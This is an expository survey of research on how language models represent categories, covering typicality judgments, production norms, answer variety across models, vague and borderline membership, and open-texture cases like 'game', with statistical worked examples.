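Every example in the experiments with coloured shapes had a label. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) studied a setting closer to how language models usually learn words. They trained a small, 68-million-parameter language model on simple children's stories mixed with text about two invented categories: pezzdens, which are fast, and valins, which are poor.

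In one version, the added text only repeated the general claim, as in "pezzdens are fast". Other versions described individual members, exceptions, or circumstances that made the feature more or less likely. Another mixed all of these. Mun and colleagues then checked whether the probability of the feature changed sensibly with context. In their aeroplane example, compared with "airplanes are", "fast" should be more likely after "airplanes with strong engines are", about as likely after "red airplanes are", less likely after "airplanes with broken engines are", and least likely after "slow airplanes are".

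When the text only repeated the general claim, the model passed the test with irrelevant details 90% of the time, but a helpful circumstance raised the feature's probability only 3% of the time. When the text described circumstances, the model passed the test with irrelevant details only 35% of the time, but a helpful circumstance raised the probability 62% of the time. The mixture did best overall, passing 51% of the comparisons, against 47% for repetition alone. Rule-like statements thus taught the model a default that helpful circumstances rarely strengthened, while varied text made the model somewhat more flexible.

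The overall scores differ only slightly, and guessing would pass about half the comparisons. Every version of the model almost always failed to distinguish a weakened association from a contradicted one. Mun and colleagues also gave each category only one characteristic feature, so they tested whether context changes a feature, not whether a model can judge membership from several overlapping features. They also found that, in existing language models, features that the training text often stated verbatim tended to score slightly worse, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant.

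### From invented categories to everyday words

The held-out test is hard to run on "game" because experimenters would have to know which features matter, find activities with every relevant combination of them, and remove one combination from the training text. Features of natural categories also tend to occur together. Competition, for example, usually comes with the possibility of winning, so there may be few natural examples of one without the other.

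In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) gave five language models lists of four members of a category, such as four sports. The models had between 1 and 7 billion parameters. The study used about a hundred categories for which people had supplied examples. After such a list, the models assigned higher probability to other members of the category as the next word than to words from outside it.

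Lepori and colleagues then tried to predict how the list changed a model's internal representation of the last word. They averaged the embeddings of the four words and applied the same transformation to every list, strengthening some directions and weakening others. On new lists, its predictions reached over 80% of the best achievable score in most of the models' layers. The transformation also worked on categories that were not used to fit it. A more flexible method that could adjust to each list did no better.

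The models therefore seem to find what four words have in common by forming something like a prototype, in which some features count more than others. Lepori and colleagues contrast this with searching through a set of candidate rules. Typical examples also helped. In the model they examined most closely, the representation moved towards "sport" quickly when the list began with standard sports, but only after several more examples when it began with unusual ones.

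Word order had a large effect, which the method doesn't account for. The transformation improved predictions of the models' outputs for three of the five models, made no difference for one and made predictions worse for the other. Lepori and colleagues also didn't test their account against one based on separate comparisons with each example. Their categories were familiar, so the models may have been recognising categories they already had. One of these was "prime number", which has a definition, so results of this kind, like the typicality ratings for odd numbers, don't show that a category lacks one.

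With natural words, prototypes and remembered examples are also hard to tell apart by accuracy. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) classified things using representations taken from language models. Comparing each item with category prototypes was about 91% accurate, and comparing it with individual members was about 87% accurate. This small difference doesn't settle which method, if either, a language model uses.

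## Typicality tests on language models

People consider a chair a better example of furniture than a vase. If a language model has learned the concept of furniture from text, it should show a similar preference, and researchers have tested for one since word2vec. The correlations they report between models and people range from below zero to above 0.9. Some of this range reflects improvement in the models, but a lot of it comes from differences between the tests.

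Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that a model lacks a definition of furniture, because people give graded ratings to odd numbers too.

### Three ways to test a model

One way to test typicality is to compare the model's next-word predictions. The experimenter enters "A robin is a", notes the probability the model assigns to "bird" as the next word, and repeats this with "A penguin is a". This works even on models that can't follow instructions. But reporting bias can distort the probabilities, because people rarely write anything as obvious as "a robin is a bird".

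Another way to test typicality is to ask the model to rate how typical an item is of its category, for example from 1 to 10, as psychologists ask people to do. The prompt usually explains what typicality means, and a chatbot's training text probably included explanations of it too, since robins and penguins are the standard textbook example of typical and atypical birds.

The experimenter can also ask the model to name one or more birds and record which ones it names most often. Psychologists give people the same task, often with a limit of 30 seconds per category, and score each item by the proportion of participants who name it. They call the resulting tables production norms. Words that come to mind easily score high in these norms, even if they are not especially good examples of the category.

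Scores from these tests aren't interchangeable. Some studies compare a model's ratings with people's ratings, and others compare them with production norms, which measure something slightly different. Scores also depend on whether researchers calculate a correlation within each category or across all items. Suppose people rank three birds and three tools from best example of their category to worst as robin, hammer, owl, ladder, penguin, string. A model that assigns "bird" a higher probability than "tool" in every context might rank them as robin, owl, penguin, hammer, ladder, string. The model's order matches people's perfectly within birds and within tools, but across all six items Spearman's ρ is only 0.71.

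Including non-members in the list can also raise a correlation, because a model can then get much of its score just by distinguishing members of the category from non-members.

### Predicting the category

Early results were poor. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (Vemuri, Shah and Varma, 2024) describes a study that estimated typicality from word2vec embeddings. The estimates had an average correlation of only 0.29 with people's judgements across 16 categories.

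Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, compared the predictions of early transformers, such as BERT and GPT-2, with typicality ratings that Rosch collected from 209 English speakers and published in 1975. The ratings cover 565 items in ten categories. "Game" isn't one of the categories, but the items include 59 sports and 60 toys.

Misra and colleagues measured only the probability of the category word, given the item. If they had measured the probability of the whole sentence, common items would have had an advantage just for being common. Some models also split rare words into pieces, which would have distorted the result. RoBERTa, for example, splits "ostrich" into "ostr" and "ich", and it gives the second piece a probability close to 1 when it follows the first.

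Over all 565 items, ρ was between 0.24 and 0.41, and larger models tended to do better. The models separated typical from atypical items less sharply than people did. Misra and colleagues' baseline was a much simpler program that predicts each word from the four before it, using counts from Wikipedia. It did worst, but several of the smaller transformers were barely better. "A robin is a bird" is five words long, so the program could do fairly well simply because Wikipedia contains such sentences about some birds and not others. A correlation of about 0.25 on this test is little evidence that a model has a concept.

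The baseline program was no use in the second test, of the models' inferences. People are more likely to believe that all birds have an unfamiliar property if they learn that robins have it than if they learn that penguins do. Misra and colleagues gave the models sentences with invented words, such as "Robins can dax", and measured the probability that "All birds can dax" came next.

A model might repeat "can dax" about any category, or respond to the word "robins" regardless of the rest of the sentence. Misra and colleagues therefore also measured the probability of the same conclusion about a wrong category, and of the right conclusion after scrambling the first sentence. When they adjusted the scores for both, the correlation with typicality remained, at between 0.27 and 0.45. The models cannot have learned from their training text that robins dax, so this is better evidence than the first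 test, though larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

Misra and colleagues' results don't really support their general conclusion that text alone is not enough to learn typicality. The models were tiny by current standards, and the main correlations pooled all ten categories, which can hide agreement within each one.

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, repeated the first test and looked at the categories separately. They also made 50 variants of each model by randomly switching off about a tenth of its neurons, to see whether the results would hold after small changes. The correlations persisted in nearly every category but varied a lot across categories, and the pooled correlations were lower than those from the original models.

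Roberts and colleagues also measured each model's certainty by how closely its variants agreed. In models like BERT, which predict a missing word from the text on both sides, the variants agreed more about typical items than about atypical ones, as people do. In models that predict each word from the text before it, as chatbots do, the variants agreed *less* about typical items. Roberts and colleagues suspect that this is because people rarely write "a sparrow is a bird", but they couldn't check, since GPT-2's training text isn't public. If they are right, word predictions are a poor way to test chatbots, because the more obvious a fact is, the less often the training text states it.

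Vemuri and colleagues returned to embeddings and compared each item's embedding with the average for its category. They used 27 categories and production norms from 250 people. The best model, MiniLM, had an average ρ of 0.43. GloVe, an older method that gives each word a single fixed embedding, had 0.42, while a newer embedding model from OpenAI had 0.30. It seems unlikely that GloVe has learned more about categories than OpenAI's model, so this measure may not capture much of what a model has learned about them. Adding an image model raised the best average ρ to 0.50, but an extra predictor can't make this kind of fit worse, so the increase is only weak evidence that images provide information missing from text.

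### Asking for a rating

Correlations rose sharply once models could follow instructions. In *Uncovering the Semantics of Concepts Using GPT-4*, Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 short descriptions of books and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how typical each was of the mystery or romance genre. They also asked it how typical 900 tweets by members of the US Congress were of each major party. About ten people had rated each book and about fifteen each tweet. The table gives the correlations between GPT-4's ratings and people's average ratings.

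| Concept | All texts | Texts that belong to the category | Texts that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Romance | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Democratic Party | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Republican Party | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The figures for all texts are high, but half the books in the mystery test weren't mysteries, so GPT-4 could score fairly well just by telling mysteries from other books. The figures for texts within the category measure typicality better, because ranking one mystery above another is like ranking a robin above a penguin as an example of a bird. These figures are much lower, especially for the parties. Part of the drop is expected, because people's ratings vary less within a category, so small disagreements affect the figures more.

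Le Mens and colleagues asked two older OpenAI models the same questions. GPT-3.5 did nearly as well as GPT-4 on the full set of books, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.87. A model from the GPT-3 family had correlations of -0.06 and -0.27, and rated more than 90% of the tweets at exactly 50. These results are better evidence of how well it follows instructions than of what concepts it has. Le Mens and colleagues got excellent results from a GPT-3 model after training it further, but that training may also have taught it something about the categories.

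*Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (Gupta, Haarer and colleagues, 2025) reports GPT-4o-mini's typicality ratings for examples of eight categories, including fruits, vehicles and sports, in five languages. The researchers told the model to answer as a 35-year-old living in the relevant country and used the robin and the penguin to explain typicality. They averaged ten ratings of each item and compared the resulting ranking with production norms from that country. The table gives the average correlation over the eight categories. The last column is an outside estimate of each language's share of the training text, which OpenAI doesn't publish.

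| Language | Average ρ | Source of the norms | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.74 | 200 students | 2.9% |
| English | 0.69 | 246 adults in the US | 28% |
| German | 0.46 | 20 people | 1.8% |
| Spanish | 0.44 | 284 students | 2.8% |
| Portuguese | 0.17 | over 300 children | 2.3% |

The amount of text doesn't explain these differences well, since French did best with about a tenth as much text as English. The norms may explain some of the low figures. The Portuguese norms came from children as young as three, but the model answered as an adult.

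Agreement was high for animals and, in most of the languages, for sports, but generally low for professions, vegetables and vehicles. People in different countries also disagree about typical examples. Gupta and colleagues compared the human norms with one another and found no average correlation between two languages above 0.71, so 0.69 and 0.74 are high.

When the prompts were in German or Spanish, the model's answers agreed better with the American norms (above 0.58) than with the norms from Germany or Spain. Its answers may reflect a rather American view of these categories in any language. But the cross-language comparison used only items that appeared in all five sets of norms, typically about ten per category, and these may be easier to rank.

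### Naming examples

Models seem to do worse when they have to generate the examples themselves. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and drinking glasses, and gave the same task to eight open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. They then compared the five examples people produced most readily with the five each model produced most readily. Even for the best model, only 24% matched on average.

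Some of the models' answers differed from people's but were still sensible. For "dog", people's top five were Labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. Nemo, the best model in this comparison, gave German shepherd, golden retriever, beagle, Labrador and husky. Other answers were mistakes. One model listed the five-armed candelabrum, which exists, and then versions with other numbers of arms, including thirteen, that don't appear in a large collection of Italian text.

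Pedrotti and colleagues also took the examples that people named most and least readily for each category, and checked which one made the sentence "... is a type of ..." more probable according to a model. The best model gave the more readily named example the higher probability 73% of the time for categories with few common kinds, but only 61% for categories with many. Guessing would give 50%. The model also did better when people's preference was stronger. However, the test used the probability of the whole sentence, which gave common phrases an advantage that Misra and colleagues took care to remove.

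None of these models is recent. Parikh (2026) tested newer ones in *The One-Word Census*, but asked them to name examples rather than rate typicality. There seems to be no comparable study of typicality ratings from this year's models. Parikh put 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model answered each request eight times, with a single word. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer 95% of those for tools.

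Parikh compared these answers with production norms from American students, published in 2004, using the first example each student gave. For the 14 categories with full figures for people, Parikh gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer. On average, the most common answer took 75% of the models' votes but only 34% of people's. The effective number of answers, meaning how many equally popular answers would give the same variety, was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for people. The most common answer was the same for models and people in only 5 of the 14 categories, although 92% of the models' votes went to answers that at least one person had given.

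The students listed as many examples as they could, whereas the models were asked for one word. Small changes in wording also affect the answers. "Diamond" made up 30% of the answers when Parikh asked for a gemstone and 88% when he asked for "a precious stone". Still, these details are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Votes for the oak can't show that a model's concept of a tree contains little else. If a hundred people all rank the same fifty trees in the same order and each names the top one, that tree gets every vote and the effective number of answers is 1, although each person could grade all fifty. The census measures only how much models agree with one another about the best answer.

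Eight answers from the same model don't reveal this either, because how often a model gives an answer depends on how it turns probabilities into words. A setting called temperature, T, changes each probability pᵢ to

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose a model gives oak a probability of 0.5, pine 0.3 and maple 0.2. At a temperature of 1, it outputs them in those proportions. At 0.25, it outputs "oak" 87% of the time, and close to 0 it does so almost every time. The three trees stay in the same order at every temperature, so the correlation between that order and people's ranking would also stay the same.

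Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, saw similar effects in word associations, where participants give the first word that comes to mind. For "beach", people gave 30 different answers, and 47% of people said "sand". Qwen, the largest of the three models tested, said "sand" all 100 times at a temperature of 1. Rodriguez and colleagues compare it to a single "prototypical" participant. On that view, a hundred answers from one model are more like repeated answers from one person than answers from a hundred people. Raising the temperature made the models' answers more varied but less typical of human answers.

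Parikh requested a temperature of 1 throughout, so a low setting doesn't explain the lack of variety in the census. But later training can also reduce variety. Parikh ran the census on successive versions of OLMo 3.1, an open model whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. The version trained only to predict text gave the most common answer among the 105 models 23% of the time. After training on example conversations, this rose to 54%. Part of the increase came from the model learning to answer requests at all.

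Parikh therefore also examined the probabilities of about six popular answers in each category. The text-only version already ranked the 105 models' most common answer first in 68% of the categories, and training on conversations didn't raise that figure. So models seem to favour oak over other trees mostly because they are trained to predict text, but they rarely give other answers largely because of what developers do afterwards.

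Models can also name less typical members of a category when asked. Parikh asked 44 of the models for "an unusual fruit", and durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers. The answers varied more than they did for ordinary fruits, with 12 different fruits instead of 4, but most came from the less typical end of the scale.

The census shows some differences between models and people at the top of the scale. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people but made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers. This doesn't show that the models treat an orange as a poor example of a fruit. When asked to name a country, 66% of people named their own, the United States, compared with 2 of the models' 820 answers. Those people presumably didn't think France was a worse example of a country.

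### Word frequency

Common words are easier for models to predict and come to mind more readily for people. A model might therefore agree with people about typicality just because both favour common words.

The evidence suggests that word frequency has some effect, but not enough to explain the results. Roberts and colleagues found no correlation between how typical Rosch's items are and how often they appear in BERT's training text. In the census, the models' favourite answer was the most common word among their answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, "potato" is more common than "carrot", but carrot took 92% of the answers for vegetables and potato less than 1%. If the models had chosen among their answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourite would have taken 12% on average, but it took 63%. Within categories, the correlation between how common a word is and how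 often the models gave it averaged 0.30.

Frequency can fully account for the correlation between a model's ratings and the production norms only if its correlations with the two, multiplied together, equal that correlation. For GPT-4o-mini's 0.69 in English, frequency would have to correlate at about 0.83 with both, since 0.83 × 0.83 is 0.69. That is far above the 0.30 in the census. Frequency could still account for part of the 0.69, because production norms favour common words and Gupta and colleagues didn't control for this.

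Frequency may also affect how well a model learns a category. Roberts and colleagues found that typicality had a stronger effect on BERT's predictions in categories whose items appeared more often in its training text. The correlation was 0.70 across the ten categories and 0.98 without tools and toys. Ten categories is a small sample, and leaving out the two that didn't fit the pattern makes the higher figure hard to trust. But it would make sense for a model to learn more about which members of a category are central if it has read more about them. In that case, a model's competence with one category would be a poor guide to its competence with another, though its agreement with people wouldn't be spurious.

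### Published ratings in the training text

Rosch's ratings and many production norms are public, so a model may have been trained on the answers that researchers compare it with. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out for GPT-4o-mini. The risk is probably greatest when researchers ask a chatbot to rate familiar English examples, because the published studies used almost exactly the same task.

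Two of the studies largely avoid the problem. Le Mens and colleagues used tweets from 2023, and GPT-4's main training data ended in September 2021, so neither the tweets nor people's ratings of them should have been in that data. Their book data is less safe, since the books' descriptions and genres were probably online. Pedrotti and colleagues collected their Italian examples in 2023 and didn't release them before testing the models. In both studies the models agreed with people better than chance, so at least some of the models' sensitivity to typicality doesn't come from copying published answers.

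Across all the tweets, GPT-4's correlations with people (0.85 and 0.78) were higher than GPT-4o-mini's with the English and French norms. Among tweets from a single party, which are a better test of typicality, they were lower (0.42 and 0.50). Leaked norms could partly explain that gap, but Le Mens and colleagues also used a different model, kind of item and measure, so we can't tell how much leaks contributed.

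Researchers could test whether a model has memorised published typicality norms by taking a category that has them, adding members that no published list includes, and collecting new ratings from people for all the items. If the old and new items were equally familiar and covered a similar range of typicality, a model that had memorised the norms should agree with people much better on the old ones. If a model agreed with people equally well on both, memorised norms would be an unlikely explanation.

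## Borderline, unfamiliar and context-dependent cases

A model could rank pieces of furniture exactly as people do and still treat the category differently. Suppose that, when asked whether something is furniture, it always says "yes" to anything it ranks above bookends and "no" to anything it ranks below. Its category would then have a sharp boundary. To detect such a boundary, researchers have to ask about membership often enough to see how much the answers vary.

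### How people answer

The students in *Natural categories* disagreed with one another about items like bookends, and often changed their own answers when asked again. According to figures quoted in *Concepts Don’t Work That Way*, they changed their minds 22% of the time about borderline items, but less than 3% of the time about the best examples and clear non-members. Carelessness alone would not explain this difference, because it would have affected all the items.

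Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, compares these answers with typicality ratings for 482 items in 17 categories. As typicality rises, the share of students who say "yes" stays near zero at first, climbs smoothly through the middle of the scale and levels off near 100%. A simple threshold model fits this curve well:

P(yes) = Φ((s − t) / σ)

Here s is the item's similarity to the category, t is the threshold, σ is the width of the borderline region, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An item at the threshold gets "yes" half the time, and one that is σ above it gets "yes" 84% of the time. Robins and penguins are both far enough above the threshold that everyone calls them birds, but robins are further above it and so more typical. The model with the sharp boundary for furniture has a σ close to zero.

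Typicality ratings don't perfectly match people's judgments of category membership. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, found that looking like a member raised an item's typicality more than its chance of being counted as a member, while its underlying nature had more effect on membership judgments. Unfamiliarity also affected the typicality ratings.

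A 70–30 split among people can arise in two ways. If 70 people out of 100 always say "yes" and 30 always say "no", nobody changes their answer between two sessions. If all 100 have a 70% chance of saying "yes" each time, about 42% (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) will change their answer. The students' 22% suggests a mixture of firm disagreement and wavering. But wavering alone would produce about the same figure if most of the middling items had splits of around 87 to 13.

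Asking one model the same question repeatedly measures only how much its answers vary. A model that always answers "yes" about a borderline case might therefore resemble one person with a firm opinion, but it would be a poor guide to how people in general use the word. If every other model also answered "yes", models as a group would lack the disagreement found among people.

### Scoring a spread of answers

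Suppose 70% of people say patience is a game, though the real figure is surely higher. The table adds invented figures for three other activities and for two models, each asked the same question many times.

| Share of "yes" answers | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Patience | 70% | 65% | 100% |
| Throwing a ball at a wall | 40% | 45% | 0% |
| War | 0% | 5% | 0% |

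Both models usually give the majority's answer for every activity, so a test that compared only their most common answers would give each full marks. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, use two measures that can separate them. One is the average gap between the model's share of "yes" answers and people's:

D = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

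where pᵢ is people's share for item i and qᵢ is the model's. The gap is 5 percentage points for Model A and 17.5 for Model B.

The other measure shows whether the model is divided on the same items as people. It is the correlation between people's variance on each item, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the model's. Variance is highest for an even split and zero when all the answers agree. The correlation is almost 1 for Model A, but it can't be calculated for Model B, whose variance is zero on every item. This measure can miss disagreement between the model and people, because a model that says "yes" to an item 20% of the time has the same variance as people who say it 80% of the time.

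A third method, comparing each answer with that of a randomly chosen person, would favour the wrong model. On patience, Model B would agree with that person 70% of the time. A model that said "yes" exactly as often as people do would agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), as often as two randomly chosen people would agree.

Training can create the same incentive. If developers reward a model for giving the answer that most people expect, it does best by always saying "yes". Training to predict text has a different effect, because it penalises a model for assigning a low probability to what comes next. If 70% of the relevant passages continued with "yes", the average penalty would be 0.88 bits for a model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.7 and about 2 bits for one that gave it 0.99. This only helps if the text reflects how people would answer, and people seldom write down how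 they would classify patience.

### Do models waver where people do?

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines "ambiguity collapse" as a model settling on one interpretation of a term that legitimately has several. The definition covers vague terms, which have a clear meaning but an unclear boundary. In one of the paper's examples, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand.

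Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one interpretation to be useful. They worry more when a model does this than when a person does, because one model answers so many people, who may treat its answer as final. If enough people did so, the word might acquire a boundary that its speakers had never drawn. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often models reduce a disputed term to one interpretation.

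Some evidence comes from tests in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. People often disagree about the answer. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) measured models' uncertainty with normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the probability is on one answer and 1 when it is spread evenly over all three. An even split between two answers would score about 0.63. Models varied considerably, but three versions of Google's Gemma 3 scored only 0.01 to 0.045, so they were almost certain of nearly every answer.

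A model might be able to estimate how much people disagree even if its own answers don't vary. Ni and colleagues tested this with hate speech, emotions in online posts, and preferences between chatbot answers. They either asked a model what proportion of people would apply a label, or asked it ten times for the label people were most likely to choose and counted the answers. The direct estimate was closer to people's actual split in over 90% of comparisons. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because a model that correctly names the most likely label should name the same one all ten times. Still, it shows that repeated answers can miss disagreement that the model can estimate when asked directly.

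Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models with models trained to reason on problems that have one checkable answer. On items where at least a third of people were in the minority, the reasoning models' estimates were better in only 18% of comparisons. This training is a more likely cause than reasoning itself, because ordinary chat models usually did better when told to think step by step, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

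Insurance disputes provide a test closer to "Is patience a game?" In one American case, a contractor insured for "landscaping" installed a trampoline in a family's garden, where their daughter was later injured. The court had to decide whether installing it was landscaping, and one judge consulted language models about the word's ordinary meaning. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 invented disputes of this kind, which 1,338 Americans had already judged. The models' answers were at best moderately correlated with people's.

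The models' answers also changed with small differences in wording, such as "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". This differs from the wavering of the students in 1978, who changed their answers to the *same* question, and mostly on borderline items. The comparison with people is also slightly uneven, because only the people could answer "can't decide".

Words like "few" and "many" have borderline cases too. In *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) had 203 people rate how accurately statements such as "There are many horses in the image" described 1,089 pictures. They also tested five models that accept images on the same statements. The models that could give a rating from 0 to 100 nearly always gave one at or near one end of the scale.

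The probabilities that some models assigned to the statements themselves were more graded. In the best model, they correlated with people's ratings at 0.22 to 0.54, depending on the word. A model's explicit verdict may therefore be cruder than its use of the same word. But these were small models, and Wong and colleagues compared them only with people's average ratings, so the results don't show whether the models varied as much as people did. Wong and colleagues also cite a text-only study that asked questions such as whether "many" balls are yellow when 234 out of 500 are. In that study, models agreed with people less on vague words like "many" than on precise ones.

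### Where experts disagree about a word's meaning

Professional lexicographers also disagree when a dictionary divides a word's meaning finely. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had three lexicographers choose the right WordNet sense for words in real sentences. One sentence said there was no "evidence" that passion had driven a jury. One chose the legal sense, and the other two chose the everyday sense of grounds for belief.

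Philippov and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. κ is 1 when agreement is perfect. If two people agree on 80% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6.

The main comparison used 307 hard items and three leading models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. On the fine distinctions, agreement (κ) was 0.600 between experts and 0.551 between experts and models, a small but statistically significant gap. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, the figures rose to 0.805 and 0.812, and the difference was no longer significant.

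Some of the rise was inevitable, because merging senses can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Philippov and colleagues therefore also merged senses at random into groups of the same sizes. The random groups raised the models' accuracy on the hard items by an average of 9 to 10 percentage points, whereas the real groups raised it by 19 to 22. So the experts and models mostly had trouble with the same fine distinctions.

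Matching the experts' level of agreement doesn't rule out ambiguity collapse. In the patience example, a model that always said "yes" agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other, and κ has the same weakness. Agreement between models is more revealing. With the merged senses it was 0.932, compared with 0.805 between experts, so the three models' answers varied less than the three lexicographers' did. The concentration of models' most common examples in Parikh's census fits this pattern. Philippov and colleagues suspect that models trained on much the same text share biases.

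### An accidental mop

People also have to decide what to call things that are normal in some respects and odd in others. A 2004 experiment described an object made of thick cloth on a long stick, which Jane makes for wiping up water and John later uses on a spill. In other versions, the experimenters changed one detail:

- the object's history: the cloth and stick become attached by accident while Jane is cleaning the attic
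- its structure: it has plastic bags instead of cloth
- the user's goal: John picks it up absent-mindedly
- his action: he presses the bare end of the stick against the water

People rated how appropriate it was to call the object a mop, whether the story illustrated what a mop is for, and whether John was likely to have wiped up the water. Other stories involved a pencil and a whistle. Changing the object's structure affected the ratings of the name more than any other change did. So an object that was made by accident but can soak up water is a better candidate for the word "mop" than one that was made to be a mop but can't soak up water.

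Musker and Pavlick (2023), in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, gave the stories to two OpenAI models. GPT-4's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with people's, and structure again mattered most in naming the object. GPT-3's correlation was 0.67, partly because it used the rating scale badly. With yes-or-no questions it rose to 0.81, but the user's action, not structure, mattered most in naming the object.

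GPT-3's answers to the three questions were also highly correlated with one another, at 0.93 or above. In people, answers about the name correlated with answers to the other two questions at only 0.64 and 0.60. GPT-3 may have detected that a story was odd without distinguishing what mattered for the name from what mattered for drying the floor. Yet it had correctly answered 13 of 15 ordinary questions about mops, pencils and whistles, so correct answers to such questions are weak evidence that a model can make this distinction.

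GPT-4's yes-or-no answers were more polarized than people's ratings, and their correlation with those ratings was slightly lower, at 0.88. When GPT-4 gave ratings instead, its judgments were graded. The question format therefore partly explains the sharp boundary in this case, whereas the image models that Wong and colleagues tested gave extreme answers even on a scale.

Musker and Pavlick hesitate to conclude that GPT-4 processes these concepts as people do. They tested only three objects, and the original study had been public for years. The results also fit a weighted sum in which structure has the most weight, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-4 relies on a rule or on similarity.

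### Cases that nobody foresaw

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called a related feature of concepts "open texture" in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". He asked what we should say about a creature that seems to be an ordinary cat but then grows to a gigantic size. Our use of "cat" does not settle the answer. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, because "cat" may have no borderline cases in practice and still leave such possibilities undecided. He thought that most empirical concepts have open texture, and that no definition could anticipate every possibility.

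People classify such cases differently, and not everyone follows the expected rule. In an experiment that Hampton describes, people read about an animal whose parents were both zebras but which looked and behaved just like a horse after being given a special diet. Only a third said it was really a zebra. Similarly, only a third said that a fruit from an orange tree was really an orange when special growing conditions had made it look and taste like a lemon. A model that always applied the textbook rule that parentage determines species would classify the animal as a zebra, which is correct by that rule but differs from how most of these people used the word.

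"Game" has open texture because people keep inventing activities that may or may not count as games. To test a model on such cases, experimenters could describe activities that have never appeared in print, leaving out the words "play" and "win" so that the model can't answer from the verb alone. They could ask people and the model whether each activity is a game, then ask again two weeks later. They could then compare people with the model on the share of "yes" answers and how often their answers change.

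The most useful activities would be ones where Suits's definition and similarity to familiar games give different answers. For example:

- A woman eats her lunch with her left hand purely for the challenge. She accepts an unnecessary obstacle for the sake of the activity, so this meets Suits's conditions, but it doesn't look much like a game.
- Some children walk round a lamp post chanting bus numbers and all jump when a bus comes. There is no obstacle to overcome, so Suits would probably call this a dance, but it looks a lot like ring-a-ring-a-roses.

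If a model consistently accepted the lunch and rejected the lamp post, that would suggest it was using a hidden rule like Suits's. The opposite answers would suggest it was judging by similarity. A mixed pattern that matched people's answers would best support the claim that the model has the ordinary concept, whatever mechanism produced its answers.

### When a game is the wrong sort of game

Wittgenstein's example of someone who is asked to show children a game and teaches them to gamble with dice raises a different problem. A person could know exactly which activities are games and still make this mistake.

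Context can affect a word in at least two ways. One is by moving the threshold for applying it. Hampton points out that a big ant is much smaller than a small elephant, and Wong and colleagues remark that twenty people at a conference are hardly "many", but twenty toddlers might be. The order of the items stays the same in these cases, since thirty toddlers are still more than twenty. Context can also change which features matter, and this can reverse the order. Chess is a better answer than ring-a-ring-a-roses to "Suggest a game for two retired engineers", but a worse one to "Suggest a game for a three-year-old's party". Moving a threshold along a single ranking of games can't produce both answers, but the exemplar model can produce them if the request changes how much attention each feature gets.

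Wittgenstein's dice example would make a poor test item for a chatbot. The passage is probably in its training text, and developers may have trained it to keep gambling away from children, so it could give the right answer without understanding what kind of game was meant. The request "Bring a game for the train" avoids both problems. Croquet is harmless and certainly a game, but it can't be played on a train, so someone who brought a croquet set would have misunderstood the request.

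An experimenter could give people and a model the same list of games and several such requests, and check whether the model's choices changed between requests in the same way as people's. The experimenter should also ask, after each request, whether croquet is a game. If the model now answered "no", it would have confused what suits the occasion with what belongs to the category. If it answered "yes" but still chose croquet when the request ruled it out, it would have classified croquet correctly but misinterpreted the request.

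## Whether models can state what they can apply

People who can't say what makes something a game can still tell games from other activities, and this gap between applying a concept and stating it is a familiar sign of tacit knowledge. It is tempting to reason the same way about a language model. If the model's knowledge is tacit, we might expect it to judge well and explain badly. But a model's labels and its explanations can come apart for at least three reasons:

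- **The knowledge is tacit.** The model's verdicts on chess, patience and war come from a structure that no manageable statement captures.
- **The model reports badly.** It follows a rule that would fit in a sentence, but fails to produce the sentence.
- **The knowledge is absent.** The model labels things when asked, but goes by some other property or by nothing consistent, so it has no grasp of the concept to put into words.

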